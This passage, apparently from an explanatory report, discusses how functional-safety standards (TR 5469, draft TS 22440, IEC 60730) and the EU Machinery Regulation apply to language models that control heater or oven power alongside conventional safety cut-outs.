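A model that sets heater power is hard to isolate from the safety function because it can change how often the cut-out has to act. Suppose the cut-out just meets the SIL 1 limit of one failure in ten demands. If the oven overheats once in ten years under a hysteresis rule, the cut-out would fail to stop it about once a century. If a language model makes the oven overheat once a year, the same cut-out would fail about once every ten years. At five demands a year, the cut-out would also be subject to the stricter per-hour limit. The model belongs at level C unless other fixed checks keep it from increasing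 demands on the cut-out.

Levels A to C also assume that all training takes place before use. A local model can meet this condition if its trained weights stay fixed. A cloud provider may replace the weights without the heater's owner noticing, so a contract would need to guarantee a fixed version.

TR 5469 describes three arrangements for the equipment around the model: a simple back-up without AI, a supervisor that restricts the model to safe actions, and several models whose outputs a program compares. The back-up may only need to turn the power off, as in the Simplex architecture. A supervisor with very tight limits makes the AI pointless, as does a validator that computes the oven's whole rule. Several language models may all make the same mistake, so TR 5469 recommends diversity in data, hardware, sensors and development teams. However, no single measure shows how different two models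 are.

The report is also more cautious about human supervision than the joint guidance. In its example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road takes over from an automated car because it seems to be going too slowly. An operator could likewise override a correct command to reduce heating without knowing that a sensor had detected a fault. Human supervision helps only if the supervisor has the relevant information and enough time to use it.

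### The successor in draft

ISO and IEC are turning this material into a technical specification, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. They first planned a single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, but ended that project in May 2024, and the work now has three parts.

*Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop either kind of safety function. Developers are meant to use Part 1 alongside existing safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for Part 2, proposes guidance on the same subjects.

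ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* gives examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change substantially, so a manufacturer can use it to prepare but can't claim that a product meets the finished specification.

### Household thermostats and cut-outs

Household controls have their own standard, IEC 60730, which covers automatic electrical controls such as thermostats, timers and burner controls. It sorts their software into three classes according to what could happen if it fails:

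| Class | Purpose of the software | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| A | ordinary control that nobody relies on for safety | room thermostat |
| B | preventing unsafe operation of the appliance | thermal cut-out |
| C | preventing special hazards such as an explosion | automatic gas burner control |

The class depends on the function, so one heater can contain software of more than one class. Suppose a program keeps a room at 20 °C and a separate cut-out turns the heater off if its casing gets too hot. If the program fails, the room becomes uncomfortable, but the cut-out still prevents a fire. If the cut-out fails too, there may be nothing left to stop the heater. The cut-out therefore needs stronger protection against faults, although its rule may be even simpler than the program's.

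Class B software has to detect faults in the electronics that run it, for example by checking the processor, memory and clock. Class C needs more protection, such as two processing channels that compare their results. These measures work well for a short fixed program, whose correct output engineers know in advance. They wouldn't make a language model suitable for a cut-out, because the model can produce the wrong token even when the processor and memory work correctly.

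Under IEC 60730, a language model that only chooses room temperatures would perform a class A function. It would perform a class B function if a manufacturer removed the heater's cut-out and relied on the model to prevent overheating. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use it to show that their products meet legal safety requirements.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation is a binding law adopted in 2023 to replace an older directive. Most of its rules are due to apply from 20 January 2027. It generally leaves household appliances to the EU's rules on electrical equipment, so it matters more for a factory oven with a conveyor than for a room thermostat.

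The regulation requires an independent body to assess certain products before sale, including safety components that use machine learning, perform a safety function, and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. Software can be a safety component, so a model sold to decide when a machine must stop could require this assessment.

It is less clear whether the rule covers a language model with fixed weights. On a literal reading it doesn't, because the model stops learning before sale. On a broader reading, "self-evolving" could also describe behaviour learned in training rather than programmed by hand. Even with fixed weights, a model that stores past conversations or outcomes can respond differently as its record grows. A manufacturer would be wise to settle this with an assessment body before designing a product around the literal reading.

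The rule wouldn't cover a model that sets the oven's power if a conventional cut-out performs the whole safety function. The manufacturer would still have to show that the complete machine is safe, even when the model gives the worst possible command.
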